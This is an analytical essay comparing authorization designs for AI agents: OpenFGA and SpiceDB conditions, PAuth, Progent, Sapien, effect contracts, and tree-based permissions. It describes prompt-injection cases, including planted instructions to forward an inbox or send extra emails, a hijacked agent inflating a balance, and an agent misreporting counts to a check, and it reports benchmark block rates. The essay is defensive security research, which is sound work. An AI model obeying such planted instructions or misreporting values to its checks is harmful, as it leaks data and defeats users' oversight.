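Some facts that affect access aren't links between two things. A document's department or region can be an object linked to the document, but this doesn't work well for the time of day, an IP address or the maximum size of a bank transfer. OpenFGA acknowledged this limit when it introduced conditions on tuples.

A relationship tuple with a condition applies only when a test on values sent with the check, such as the current time, succeeds. In OpenFGA's example, Anne may view a document for one hour from midnight. The check succeeds if the application sends 00:10 as the current time and fails if it sends 02:00. If the application omits the time, OpenFGA returns an error.

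SpiceDB has a similar feature called *caveats*. According to AuthZed's *ABAC on SpiceDB*, Netflix sponsored it because it identifies its applications by attributes such as region and account, as well as by name. With a caveat, one tuple can let an application copy a film only when the application runs in an approved region and account. If a check lacks a value the caveat needs, SpiceDB returns a third result besides allow and deny, and lists the missing values.

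AuthZed, a vendor describing its own product, claims that caveats combine all the power of ReBAC with most of the flexibility of attribute-based systems. It also considers storing values on each tuple more flexible than storing them on the document, because two people's access to the same document can then depend on different values. For the Acme contracts, storing values on tuples would be a disadvantage. Whether a contract is signed is a fact about the document, so each tuple would hold a copy of the same status, and somebody would have to update every copy when it changed.

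The application can instead look up the status and send it with each check, but this makes it harder to list what a user can see. In OpenFGA's example, a permission applies only to drafts. To list the drafts a user may open, the application would have to send each document's status before knowing which documents to send it for. When OpenFGA introduced conditions, its Expand request also ignored them. A company that relies heavily on conditions therefore loses some of the easy auditing that makes ReBAC attractive.

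Conditions, like Cedar's rules, depend on being given correct values. If the agent supplies the number of emails it has already sent, it can report zero every time. Even with an accurate count, two emails sent at the same moment could both pass a check for "at most one call" unless the application handles them one at a time.

### Keeping the links current

ReBAC gives correct answers only if somebody records every relevant relationship and removes it when it no longer holds. Netflix had this problem when it tested SpiceDB before caveats existed. Its applications run on groups of servers that start and stop as demand changes. Netflix would have had to store each new group's region, account and other attributes as tuples, and run another process to delete old ones. If a group started before its tuples arrived, its servers would lack permissions they needed to run. With caveats, an application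 can send most of these attributes with the permission check, so there is less to store.

Agent tasks create links that change just as quickly. OpenFGA advises deleting a task's tuples when the task completes, but an application that crashes may never delete them. An expiry date on the grant or on the agent's link limits how long the leftover access lasts, although the unused tuples stay in the database until somebody removes them.

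The ratio of checks to changes also differs from Google's. In Zanzibar's sample week, requests that read data were at least a hundred times as frequent as writes, which helps caching because most answers stay valid for a while. The Acme task would write 13 tuples and later delete them, making 26 changes. The agent makes only 11 calls, ten to read files and one to send the email, so two checks per call would total 22. An ordinary company could easily handle this volume, but Zanzibar's performance figures are weak evidence of how a system would perform when most permissions last a few minutes.

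### The summary itself

The objection in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* that is hardest to answer with stored links concerns combined outputs. The manager and the task are allowed to read all ten contracts, but Acme's account manager might not have access to the two in the legal department. The summary could reveal the terms of those two contracts even though the agent passes every check before sending it.

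The application could store a link from the summary to each of its sources, but OpenFGA's inheritance rules don't help here. A rule such as `viewer from source` would admit anyone who can view at least one source, while a cautious company would want to admit only people who can view all ten. The application could check the account manager's access to each contract before sending the email, but that takes ten more checks, and the application has to know which contracts the agent used. If a check fails, somebody still has to decide whether the manager meant to share that information.

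## The case that permissions must cover operations, not only resources

The manager who asked for the Acme summary also asked for it to be sent once, to Acme's account manager. Each design so far handles this by adding to its scheme of names, such as a recipient type in AC4A, a special file in the private tree, or a tuple for one address. Supporters of operation permissions object to this approach because they think a user authorises an *operation*, which is a call together with its arguments, such as "transfer 100 dollars to Bob". Permission to make transfers, or permission on a bank account, covers far more than that.

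### What an OAuth scope leaves out

*Beyond OAuth*, by Sharma and colleagues, applies this argument to OAuth. If a user asks an agent to transfer 100 dollars to Bob, a bank using ordinary OAuth scopes can only ask the user whether the agent may make transfers. The user must either allow transfers of any amount to anyone or give up on the task. Wording the request more precisely doesn't help, because the scope stays the same.

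The bank could offer narrower scopes, but it would need one for every combination of recipient, amount and date. Amounts also vary continuously, which is why AC4A's 200-dollar checkout limit needed its own node. And some arguments don't exist yet when the user gives permission. If the task is "pay a quarter of my Citi balance using my Chase account", nobody knows the amount until Citi reports the balance.

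An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets an application include concrete values in a permission request. Sharma and colleagues object that each call then needs its own request, with every value known in advance. The user must approve a stream of calls, including calls that involve intermediate results they never asked about, and will probably turn on automatic approval.

Common agent software doesn't check arguments by default either. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) audited the public code of LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex, and the payment company Stripe's agent toolkit. All of them limited which tools an agent could call, but none checked by default whether the values in a call were authorised. In a LangChain demonstration, a scripted model output contained a request to change a merchant's payout account to an attacker's,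 and the tool made the change. Mellafe Zuvic's own checker, ScopeGate, refused the same call because the account wasn't on the operator's list.

Developers can add such checks themselves, but small mistakes are easy to make. An early version of ScopeGate compared each payment with a ceiling and let through "NaN", the value computers use for "not a number", because NaN is never greater than anything.

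### How PAuth checks a payment

Sharma and colleagues' alternative, PAuth, treats the task itself as the permission. Each service works out which calls the task implies and accepts only those without asking the user. Suppose the user asks the agent to pay a quarter of their Citi credit card balance from their Chase account, but only if the balance is over 1,000 dollars:

1. The user signs the text of the task, and the agent passes it to Citi and Chase. The signature would reveal any change the agent made.
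2. A language model on Chase's server translates the task into a short program in a restricted form of Python. Chase never runs this program.
3. Ordinary code extracts the parts of the program that determine the transfer. The result is a *natural-language slice*, a formula for the call that Chase should receive.
4. The agent requests the balance from Citi. Citi returns 1,200 dollars in a signed *envelope*, which ties the value to the call that produced it.
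5. The agent asks Chase to transfer 300 dollars and attaches the envelope. Chase verifies Citi's signature, checks that 1,200 is more than 1,000, divides by four, and compares the result with the request.

In simplified notation, Chase's slice and three possible calls look like this:

```
let balance = Citi.getBalance(me)
assert balance > 1000
Chase.transfer(me, citi, balance / 4)

Chase.transfer(me, citi, 300)    matches, so the payment goes ahead
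Chase.transfer(me, citi, 301)    wrong amount, so Chase asks the user
Chase.transfer(me, john, 300)    wrong recipient, so Chase asks the user
```

Chase needs the envelope because it doesn't trust the agent. Without the envelope, a hijacked agent could report a balance of $4,000 and pay $1,000. For longer calculations, each service signs its result together with the formula that produced it, so the last service can check the whole chain.

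The user loses some privacy as a result. Chase receives the Citi balance, although it could have worked that out from the task and the payment. The services also receive the full text of the task, which the researchers' implementation sends to every connected service, including those the task doesn't use. If a user asks an agent to pay a clinic's bill and then email their manager about Friday, the mail service also receives the text about the clinic.

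### The AuthBench results

Sharma and colleagues built AuthBench to test PAuth. It extends AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated agent tasks. (An unrelated benchmark for coding agents is also called AuthBench.) Their benchmark has 100 tasks in banking, Slack, travel, office work and shopping. Forty-four tasks need at least three tool calls, and 26 need at least five. The researchers also wrote 634 adversarial calls, which changed an amount or recipient, used a tool the task didn't require, or skipped a condition.

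PAuth accepted every call in the 100 tasks and blocked all 634 adversarial calls. When PAuth blocks a call, it asks the user about it, so protection still depends on the user's answer. The results were the same on AgentDojo and on OpenClaw, a separate agent program. The translation into code cost 0.2 to 3.8 cents per task, depending on the model.

The perfect score for legitimate tasks depends on their wording. With the original wording, only 71 of the 100 ran without a prompt, because the other 29 left something for the agent to look up or decide. In one of those, the user asks the agent to invite a new colleague to Slack and add her to the "necessary channels". The revised version gives her name, her email address and the two channels.

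Sharma and colleagues suggest that an agent could do this rewriting itself and ask the user to confirm the new text, which would replace several prompts with one. But the agent may have found the new details in a file that an attacker controls, so the user has to check them as carefully as in any other prompt.

### What PAuth has to trust

PAuth doesn't require a trusted agent, but it does require a genuine user interface, secure connections, services that report their own data truthfully, and users who read each task carefully before submitting it. Each server's model must also translate the task correctly. GPT-4.1 did so for all 100 revised tasks, and three other models made no errors on the subsets they were given. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that these tasks were mostly clear and self-contained.

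According to the PAuth paper, translation errors would usually be harmless. PAuth accepts a call only if it matches a rule, so a wrong rule will probably block a legitimate call and cause an extra prompt. This argument is convincing for a wrong account number, but less so for a missing condition. If the model left out the 1,000-dollar test, Chase would accept a payment of 150 dollars on a balance of 600, even though the user had ruled that out.

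The paper's rules for a banking task show how subtle the translation can be. The user has moved and wants to change the rent payment to a new landlord. The rule looks for a scheduled payment that already goes to the new landlord's account. Unless the test account already had such a payment, PAuth would ask the user about a legitimate change.

The same task includes refunding 10 dollars to a friend. The rule for this refund takes the first incoming payment of exactly 10 dollars among the ten most recent transactions. If a stranger had also sent 10 dollars, the stranger might get the refund even though every signature would be valid, because an envelope proves where a value came from, not that it is the value the user meant.

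It is also unclear what prevents the agent from making a correct payment twice. Sharma and colleagues describe a check that compares a call with the rules, but they don't mention counting earlier calls that matched.

### Progent's rules on arguments

PAuth requires changes at the services, or a trusted intermediary in front of them. Progent (Shi, He et al., 2025) checks calls after they leave the agent and before they reach its tools, so a company can use it without the services' cooperation. Its rules allow or forbid a tool call depending on the call's arguments. For example, a rule might allow Slack messages to only one person. Forbid rules take priority, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.

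A language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, Progent applies a new policy P′ automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

A solver checks this condition, and any policy that would allow a new call needs approval. In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. At first the agent may only search for that email. One task on the list is to summarize recent emails and post the summary to the user's Slack account, so the agent needs approval for more tools. When the agent finds the user's Slack name, Progent automatically restricts messages to that name. Another email contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. If the model is fooled and proposes a rule for sending email, the solver classifies the change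 as an expansion, and the approver can refuse it.

Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9 to 1.0 percent on AgentDojo, and from 70.3 to 3.9 percent on a second benchmark, ASB. Shi and colleagues assumed a careless user who approved every expansion, so these results don't depend on the user's good judgement. The first set of rules alone, written before the agent read anything untrusted, reduced the AgentDojo figure to 2.5 percent.

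*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that hostile text in a tool's result could cause an update that relaxes the rules. The solver prevents this from happening silently, but the approver still has to refuse such an update. Only 6 percent of updates on AgentDojo needed approval, so a person could feasibly review them.

Progent's rules compare arguments with fixed values or patterns, and can't refer to the result of an earlier call. For the Citi payment, a model would have to read the balance, calculate a quarter of it, and write a rule allowing 300 dollars. Under PAuth, Chase's server does this calculation with ordinary code. Progent is therefore easier to adopt, but it relies on a model for a step that PAuth does with a signature and arithmetic.

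### When permitted steps add up to a leak

A rule that checks one call at a time can miss what several calls do together. Suppose the Acme agent may read the contracts and also search the web. Each permission seems reasonable, but if the agent puts a confidential price into a search query, it sends the price to the search company. *AGATE* (2026) calls such sequences compositional attacks. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) adds that an agent can break the rules even within the company, by passing confidential records to an internal planning tool that lacks the controls those records require.

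Telling the model what it may share isn't reliable. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) describes a test in which models prepared a product offer using a customer's profile. A policy listed the attributes the tool wasn't authorised to receive. Across 120 sessions with five model configurations, explicit instructions reduced disclosure but didn't consistently prevent it.

Some systems therefore enforce rules over the sequence of calls. Agent-C, the subject of *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), lets developers specify the order of calls and checks each one as the model generates it. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, describe a system that writes a new policy for every task and combines order with arguments. A Sapien policy is a pattern that the agent's calls must follow. For the Acme task, it could look like this:

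```
find_account_manager(customer="acme")@manager .
(read_file(path=PREDICATE(is_listed_contract))@contracts)+ .
send_email(to=PREDICATE(is_that_manager),
           body=PREDICATE(is_summary))
```

The dots mean "then", the plus sign means "one or more times", and the @ signs save results for later checks. The agent must look up the account manager and read a contract before it can send anything. The recipient must match the saved result. A second email would fail because the pattern contains only one, and a web search would fail too.

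The last check, `is_summary`, can't be ordinary code, so Sapien can use a second language model to determine whether the email faithfully summarizes the saved contracts. A hostile contract might cause that model to approve an unfaithful summary, but the email could still go only to the account manager.

Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent and could fool every such model check, and asked whether the policy still ruled out the attack. Sapien's policies ruled out 93 to 95 percent of 949 attacks on AgentDojo, compared with 83 to 87 percent for simple lists of permitted tools. The difference was larger on Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks where the attacks used tools that the task itself needed. Sapien ruled out 64.6 percent of the 212 attacks there, and the tool lists ruled out 32.4 percent. More than 80 percent of the remaining attacks on each benchmark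 depended on meaning, usually the meaning of text the agent wrote.

Agents using Sapien completed nearly as many tasks as unrestricted ones. But their average Toolathlon task took 679 seconds instead of 548, mainly because a model needed about two and a half minutes to write the policy.

### Permissions that outlive their use

Time matters as well as order. In the CreepScope experiments described earlier, expiring permissions stopped a planted second email that lasting ones allowed. Yu and colleagues also measured how much of the excess comes from granting permissions too early and how much from keeping them too long. If A(t) is the set of permissions available at step t and P(t) the set needed at that step, the total excess is

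Σ |A(t) \ P(t)|, summed over all steps.

For a task that reads a file, changes a setting and sends a message, with one permission for each, the count is:

| When the system grants permissions | Excess at step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three at the start, kept to the end | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Each when needed, then kept | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Each for its own step only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

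The first policy grants only permissions that the task needs, but a set of permissions can match the whole task and still include more than each step needs. Across the 12 workflows, the first policy's excess averaged 26, half from granting permissions early and half from keeping them after their last use. Giving the agent every permission in the workflow's domain raised the average to about 117, but the part from late expiry stayed at 13.

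In the mail test, the model attempted the planted second email in all 12 runs that contained it, so whether the email was sent depended entirely on the permission system. A rule on the recipient would also have stopped this email, because it was addressed to someone outside. Expiry also protects against a second message to the right person, which a recipient rule would allow.

A permission can also lapse before the operation finishes. Zhou and Zhang point out that a withdrawn approval or a changed contact may invalidate a message already in a queue. If the manager cancels the Acme task after the agent has queued the email, a check made when the agent called the mail tool comes too early, so the mail service would have to check again before sending.

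### Permissions on effects

Wei and Xiong propose to authorise the consequences of a call instead of the call itself. An *effect* records an action, the resource it affects, any recipients, and an amount where there is one. A task's grant is a set C of permitted effects. For each call c, the service supplies an *effect contract*, κ(c), which lists everything the call might cause. The system allows the call only if

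κ(c) ⊆ C.

In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to prepare an expense summary and send it to the user's manager, Alice. The grant covers reading the receipts and disclosing the summary to Alice. It doesn't cover disclosing the receipts to an outside service, so the system offers a local plan first. If the agent obeys the "also copy Bob" instruction described earlier, the email discloses the summary to Bob, which the grant doesn't cover either.

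The proposal also addresses the Acme summary, which combines contracts that different people are allowed to read. Each piece of data carries a label listing its restrictions, and anything derived from several pieces inherits the restrictions of each. A summary that draws on the legal department's contracts would keep that department's restrictions, and the agent could send it only if the grant allowed that disclosure.

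Wei and Xiong prove several guarantees, including that text the agent reads can't widen its permissions. The proofs assume that effect contracts are complete, which is hard to ensure for another company's service. Contracts can also be too cautious. If a mail service can only declare that sending might disclose data to anyone, the system will refuse even the message to Alice. Wei and Xiong state that they specify this layer but don't measure how it operates in deployment, so their work is evidence that the design is coherent but doesn't show that companies could run it.

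### Why standing limits remain useful

Permissions on resources are still needed, and Sharma and colleagues agree. They distinguish access control, which sets standing limits for all tasks, from authorisation, which covers what an agent may do for one task. A company might cap agents' payments at 500 dollars, but the cap can't replace PAuth, because it doesn't entitle an agent to pay 499 when the user asked for 100. The company still needs the cap, since PAuth would accept a payment of 5,000 dollars if somebody tricked the user into signing the task.

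Progent already combines fixed policies with task-specific rules. Administrators can write fixed policies that apply to every task, and the task-specific rules can't allow anything those policies forbid. Fixed policies are most useful when the request is vague. Tiffany and colleagues note that a request such as "handle my inbox" produces a broad policy, because many actions would fit the request.

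Capping a total also requires a limit above the level of a task. Wei and Xiong point out that if each task may spend up to B, an attacker who splits a purchase into n tasks can spend nB. Preventing this requires a single budget for the user across all tasks.

For many calls, resource and operation permissions hardly differ. A call that reads renewal.pdf has the file's name as its main argument, so a read grant on that file already covers the operation. Ten of the Acme task's eleven main calls are like this. Operation permissions add most when a call also has an amount, a recipient or some content, as the eleventh does.

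### The email to the account manager

The company could start with a standing rule that agents may email only company addresses. It could write this rule without knowing the agent's task. The rule would stop a hijacked agent from sending the contracts to an outsider, but not to the wrong colleague.

An operation permission can specify the recipient. The manager asked for "Acme's account manager" and may not know the address. If the company's customer database supports PAuth, it can return the address in a signed envelope, and the mail server can check that the agent used that address. If the address is in an ordinary text file, PAuth prompts the manager to approve the message, unless the agent has already put the address into the task and the manager has confirmed it.

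The email's body is harder to check. No server can calculate the text of a good summary in advance, so PAuth represents text written by a model with a placeholder that no actual text can match. The mail server would therefore ask the manager before sending. That is one interruption in a task with eleven calls, and it lets the manager notice before the email goes out that the summary reveals terms from the legal department's contracts. Sapien's model check would avoid the interruption, but `is_summary` tests whether the text is faithful to the contracts, and a faithful summary could include those terms.

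## What a tree can and cannot express

People who argue about whether a tree can "express" the Acme task may mean any of three things:

- whether grants on the tree can list exactly the right files as they are today
- whether the grants will keep covering the right files as people add, move and change them
- whether the grants can set conditions on a call's arguments or on earlier calls, such as "at most one email"

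In a tree that accepts grants on single files, an administrator can always list the files a task needs by attaching one grant to each, however scattered they are. The disagreement is about how long the list gets, who keeps it up to date, and how to set conditions.

### Two branches never partly overlap

Lists get long because of how the branches of a tree fit together. Let T(n) be the set of files at or below node n, and suppose some file lies in both T(a) and T(b). Every node has only one parent, so a single path leads from the root to that file, and both a and b are on it. Unless they are the same node, one is above the other, and everything below the lower node is also below the upper one. Therefore

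if T(a) ∩ T(b) ≠ ∅, then T(a) ⊆ T(b) or T(b) ⊆ T(a).

Two branches of a tree are either nested or completely separate. Alexander's *A City is Not a Tree* (1965), an essay on urban planning, defines a tree by this property and contrasts it with the overlapping parts of a city. In its example, a newsrack belongs both to a drugstore and to a second unit with the pavement and the traffic light.

The company's files overlap in the same way. Assume that all eight departments have a folder for each of the same 50 customers. Acme then has 160 files, the legal department has 1,000, and 20 files belong to both. Neither set contains the other, so no single tree can have one node for all of Acme and another for all of Legal. The designer has to choose which division goes on top:

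| Order of the levels | Grants for all of Acme (160 files) | Grants for all of Legal (1,000 files) |
|---|---|---|
| Departments on top | 8 | 1 |
| Customers on top | 1 | 50 |

The better order depends on what people ask for. If a share p of requests concern a whole customer and the rest concern a whole department, the average request takes 1 + 7p grants with departments on top and 50 − 49p with customers on top. The two are equal when p is 7/8, so customers should go on top only if more than seven in eight requests concern a whole customer. A company would have to know this share before it arranged its folders.

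The manager's request fits neither order well, because it concerns only the signed contracts. With departments on top, the options are:

| Grants | Files the agent can read | Files it doesn't need |
|---|---|---|
| 10, one on each contract | 10 | 0 |
| 5, on Acme's folder in each department | 100 | 90 |
| 5, on the departments | 5,000 | 4,990 |

Covering the contracts exactly takes a minimum of ten grants, because every folder above them also contains files the agent doesn't need. For the same reason, covering every signed contract in the company exactly takes 800 grants. A computer can easily store and check that many. The difficulty is finding the right files, which a program can do only if something other than a file's location records whether a contract is signed.

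### Files that change

A list of files goes out of date when Acme signs another contract. A grant on a folder stays correct only if people keep exactly the right files in it.

The company could divide each customer folder into "signed" and "unsigned" subfolders and move a contract when the customer signs it. Five grants on the signed subfolders would then cover the ten contracts and stay correct as customers sign more. Moving a file would change access to it, with the same risks as changing a label.

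This works for one property but not for many. Suppose the company recorded ten yes-or-no properties of each document, such as signed, expired and confidential, and gave each property its own level in the tree. To grant access based only on the property in the bottom level, the company would need a separate grant for every combination of the nine above it, or 2⁹ = 512 grants in every customer folder.

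### Conditions on calls

A plain tree check uses who is asking, what action they want and which node it concerns, so two calls that match on all three get the same answer. The Acme agent's first email to the account manager and an unwanted second one go to the same address, so the grant that allows the first also allows the second if it is still in place. A system can limit the agent to one email by removing the grant after one use, but then the code that removes the grant enforces the limit, not the tree.

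Arguments are easier to handle, because a designer can put them into the names. Upper limits on a payment fit a tree quite well. Every payment of up to $200 is also a payment of up to $500, so the $200 node can sit below the $500 node. Ranges don't fit as well, because two ranges that partly overlap, such as $100 to $300 and $200 to $400, can't both be nodes of one tree.

AC4A allows ranges like these anyway. Sharma and Grossman require a parent to cover its children but let siblings overlap, as two time intervals can. Their resource type trees can therefore describe more than a strict tree can, but a user can't assume that grants on two branches cover separate data.

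For a payment such as a quarter of the Citi balance, a system could create a node for the right amount once it had the balance, but it would need another rule to determine which node to create.

### Wildcards are attribute tests

Many path-based systems allow wildcards, which get around the nesting problem. In the company's tree, every file's path has three parts: department, customer and file name. The pattern `/*/acme/*` matches every path whose middle part is "acme". In general, a pattern (p₁, p₂, p₃) matches a path (x₁, x₂, x₃) if

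for every level i, either pᵢ is the wildcard or pᵢ = xᵢ.

A path pattern is an attribute rule. The attributes are the levels of the path, and each test checks whether a level equals a fixed value. A path must pass every test. For example, the pattern `/*/acme/*` means customer = "acme".

With wildcards, one grant can cover all of Acme and another can cover all of Legal, whichever level is on top. The two grants overlap in `/legal/acme/*`. In a strict tree, grants on two nodes can overlap only if one contains the other. Sharma and Grossman give a calendar example with the wildcard in the middle, `Year(2026)::Month(?)::Day(15)`, which covers the 15th of every month in 2026. Without the wildcard, this would take 12 grants.

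As attribute rules, though, these patterns are very limited. They can test only what is in the path, which usually doesn't include whether a contract is signed. They can't exclude one department, select contracts that expire before a certain date, or check whether a file's department matches the user's. An administrator can express "or" by writing several patterns, but this doesn't remove the other limits.

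If every department named its two signed contracts renewal.pdf and services.pdf, two patterns would cover all of Acme's contracts, but they would match 16 files, including six from departments the manager didn't ask about. If the departments chose their own file names, the patterns would miss contracts. The company could require staff to put the word "signed" in the file name, but that would just be a label stored in the name.

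Anyone who argues that a tree with wildcards is enough has therefore already accepted a small part of the case for attributes. The remaining dispute is whether agents need attributes that aren't in the path, or tests other than equality.

### Several trees

Arranging the same files in several trees also avoids the nesting problem. If one tree is organized by department and another by customer, one grant can cover all of Legal's files and another can cover all of Acme's.

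Suppose the files have three properties, namely department, customer and kind of document, and the company wants any combination of values to take a single grant. Three trees are enough:

```
department / customer   / kind
customer   / kind       / department
kind       / department / customer
```

Signed contracts in Legal, for example, are a single node in the third tree. The number of trees grows quickly with the number of properties. Four properties need six trees and ten need 252, because there are 252 ways to choose five properties out of ten and each choice has to fill the top five levels of a different tree. By a standard result in combinatorics, 252 trees are also enough. An attribute rule can test any of these combinations without a new tree.

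Combining grants from different trees doesn't solve this, because an agent can access everything that any of its grants covers. Suppose the company has only the department tree and the customer tree, and the customer tree has a level for the kind of document. An administrator who wants an agent to read Acme's two signed contracts in Legal might grant it Acme's signed contracts in the customer tree and Legal in the department tree. The agent would get all 1,014 files in either set.

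### Several parents

Letting files have several parents removes the nesting limit, because any group of files can form a collection. But the system then needs a rule for files whose parents have different grants.

In the OpenFGA examples described earlier, access to any one parent was enough. *Structure-Aware Transformers for Hierarchical Authorization in Personal AI Agents* (2026) instead uses a simulated graph of 171 permissions, some with several parents, in which an agent can hold a permission only if it holds all of that permission's parents.

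The choice makes a big difference to what a grant covers. Suppose the company puts all 800 signed contracts into one collection and also leaves each contract in its customer folder. The table shows how many files an agent could read if a file inherited access from any parent, or only when all its parents gave access:

| What the administrator grants | Any parent is enough | All parents must give access |
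|---|---|---|
| The folder /sales/acme | 20 files | 18 files |
| The collection of signed contracts | 800 files | 0 files |
| Both | 818 files | 20 files |

Neither rule limits the agent to the two signed contracts in /sales/acme. Under the stricter rule, granting both parents still opens the 18 other files in the folder, because the folder is their only parent. To grant only the contracts, the administrator would have to put them in another collection, name them individually, or use a system that can test for both conditions.

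### Deny rules

Suppose an agent may read every file in the company except one. If the administrator can only permit access, this takes 75 grants: seven on the other departments, 49 on the other customers in the same department, and 19 on the other files in the same folder. With deny rules, it takes one permission at the root and one denial on the file. A similar problem arises in cryptography when a centre has to send a message that a few revoked users can't read. Naor, Naor and Lotspiech developed a general framework for it, called Subset-Cover, in *Revocation and Tracing Schemes for Stateless Receivers*.

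The 75 grants and the two rules allow the same files today, but if the company adds a ninth department, only the two rules will cover it automatically. No set of grants alone could cover it in advance, because the only existing node above the new department is the root, and a grant on the root would open the excluded file. Deny rules on a tree therefore shorten the list and also let it remain correct after some changes that would require new grants otherwise.

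### How researchers compare permission systems

To compare how expressive two access control systems are, researchers need a definition that works even when the systems have very different parts. *Decomposing, Comparing, and Synthesizing Access Control Expressiveness Simulations* (Garrison and Lee, 2015) defines expressiveness as the range of policies a system can represent and the changes it can make to them. The paper treats a system as a set of possible states, commands that move it from one state to another, and questions such as "can this user open this file?"

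System T is at least as expressive as system S if T can *simulate* S, which means that every state and command of S can be translated into T, and T gives the same answers as S. In one example, Garrison and Lee translate access lists into roles. Each user gets a personal role, and the command "grant this user access to the file" becomes "add the file to this user's role". The same users can then open the same files in both systems.

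The same method helps show what a list of single-file grants can do. Suppose system S can grant access either to named files or to everything that belongs to Acme, while system T can grant access only to named files. If the manager allows an agent to read all of Acme's files in S, an administrator can copy the result into T as 160 grants, and at that point both systems allow the same access.

Then somebody creates a new Acme file, and S lets the agent read it. To give the same access, T has to add a grant when it creates the file. But if the manager had approved the same 160 files by name, the agent should not be able to read the new file. T has the same 160 grants in both cases, so those grants don't determine whether it should add another.

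T could get around this by storing a grant on an invented file called "all-of-acme" to record what the manager meant. Definitions of simulation differ on whether this is allowed. Garrison and Lee describe an earlier definition with an optional rule against hiding information in strings such as user names. Other definitions limit how much extra storage T may use, or how many commands it may run for each command in S. Granting all of Acme takes one command in S and 160 in T. Some definitions accept this, but others require T to use only one command for each command in S, partly so that nobody sees the system when only half of the grants are in place.

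Published comparisons can therefore appear to contradict each other when they use different definitions. Comparisons that use a loose definition also prove little. Earlier researchers had simulated several powerful models with role-based access control, in which users get permissions through roles, and had taken this as evidence of its power. In *A Theory for Comparing the Expressive Power of Access Control Models*, Tripunitara and Li used the same loose definition to simulate role-based access control in a very basic system where only a file's owner can grant access to it. They concluded that almost any model could probably be shown equal to any other under that definition.

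They propose that a simulation should also preserve security properties, such as whether a user could ever gain access to a file, or will always have it. In their strictest version, called a *state-matching reduction*, every state that one system can reach must have a counterpart that the other can reach, and the two states must give the same answer to every question. This matters for policies that link several facts, such as their example that Bob should never be able to write to a certain file while his wife, Alice, has an account. A simulation that matched Bob's access in one state and Alice's account in another would not show whether that policy holds.

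Tripunitara and Li found that a well-known form of role-based access control could not, under the strict test, simulate a simple system in which owners control access and can transfer ownership. It could do so under a weaker test that matches one question at a time. Their result contradicted earlier claims that role-based access control was more expressive.

People who say a tree can simulate attribute rules and people who say it can't may both be correct. Single-file grants can reproduce any rule's current result, but they will keep matching the rule only if somebody stores it outside the grants and reapplies it after every change.

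### What negation and deny rules add

*On the Expressive Power of Negated Conditions and Negative Authorizations in Access Control Models* (Iyer, Masoumzadeh and Narendran, 2022) compares two ways of making exceptions in access rules. A company that wants to let employees use a staff portal unless they are on leave can permit "employees who are not on leave", which uses a *negated condition*, or it can permit all employees and add a rule that denies access to anyone on leave. Using Tripunitara and Li's framework, the researchers proved that negated conditions can express everything deny rules can, and some things they can't.

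The same researchers extended this comparison to six kinds of rule system. Masoumzadeh, Narendran and Iyer (2026), in *Expressiveness and Convertibility of Rule-Based Access Control Policies*, treat a condition as anything that is true or false about a request, so their results apply both to attributes and to relationships. They begin with a policy on three conditions. For the company's files, c1 could mean that a file belongs to Acme, c2 that it belongs to Legal, and c3 that it is confidential:

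```
With negated conditions         With a deny rule that overrides
permit if c1 and not c3         permit if c1
permit if c2 and not c3         permit if c2
                                deny   if c3
```

Three conditions can be true or false in eight combinations. Both versions permit the same three combinations (c1 alone, c2 alone, and c1 with c2), so the two policies are equivalent.

Not every policy can be written both ways. Suppose an agent may read everything in Legal except the Acme folder, but may read the renewal contract inside that folder. Access changes from allowed to denied and back to allowed as you move down the tree. If rules can test only whether a file is below a given node, and denials always override permissions, the denial on the Acme folder also blocks the renewal contract. The administrator could deny the other 19 files one by one, but the agent could then read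 any file added to the folder later.

A system that applies the first matching rule can handle this case with three rules in the right order:

```
1. permit  /legal/acme/renewal.pdf
2. deny    everything in /legal/acme
3. permit  everything in /legal
```

Masoumzadeh and colleagues work out exactly which policies each of their six models can express. In this table, the last four rows describe what happens as more of the conditions become true:

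| Rule system | Policies it can express |
|---|---|
| Permit rules with negated conditions | Any |
| Permit and deny rules, first match decides | Any |
| Permit and deny rules, deny wins, refuses by default | Access is open in at most one unbroken stretch |
| Permit and deny rules, permit wins, allows by default | Access is closed in at most one unbroken stretch |
| Permit and deny rules, permit wins, refuses by default | Once access opens, it stays open |
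| Permit and deny rules, deny wins, allows by default | Once access closes, it stays closed |

The allow policies of a cloud hierarchy belong in the fifth row if each condition is that a resource lies below a certain node. A file is accessible if it is below a node with a grant, and being below other nodes as well can't remove that access. If deny policies override the grants, the hierarchy belongs in the third row.

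They also prove that adding deny rules to a language that already has negated conditions doesn't let it express any more policies. Cedar has both, so a company could express the same policies without its forbid rules. The proof assumes that every condition is either true or false, so it doesn't cover rules that fail because a file has no label.

Forbid rules still make policies easier to maintain, because without them every new permit rule has to repeat "and not c3".

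A company that moves to a simpler system may also want to know whether the new system can express its current policy. Masoumzadeh and colleagues prove that checking this is co-NP-complete when the old system uses negated conditions and the new one uses overriding deny rules instead. No known method for such problems is guaranteed to stay efficient as policies grow, but the researchers report that their earlier method, based on logic solvers, takes a reasonable time in practice.

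### The most expressive system may not suit the job

A company needs a system that can express its own policies with acceptable overhead, not one that can express every policy. Masoumzadeh and colleagues warn that extra features complicate policies and make mistakes more likely. Garrison, Lee and Hinrichs (2013), in *The Design and Demonstration of an Actor-Based, Application-Aware Access Control Evaluation Framework*, call the problem of choosing such a system *suitability analysis*. They first rule out systems that can't safely do the job, then simulate the expected work on the rest and compare overheads such as storage and administration.

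The test case was a group messaging service. A person who joins a group can choose whether to see earlier messages, and a person who leaves may or may not keep access to the messages posted so far. Members of the same group may therefore have access to different messages. This is awkward to express with roles, because everyone with a role gets the same permissions, so even a group of three people may need three roles.

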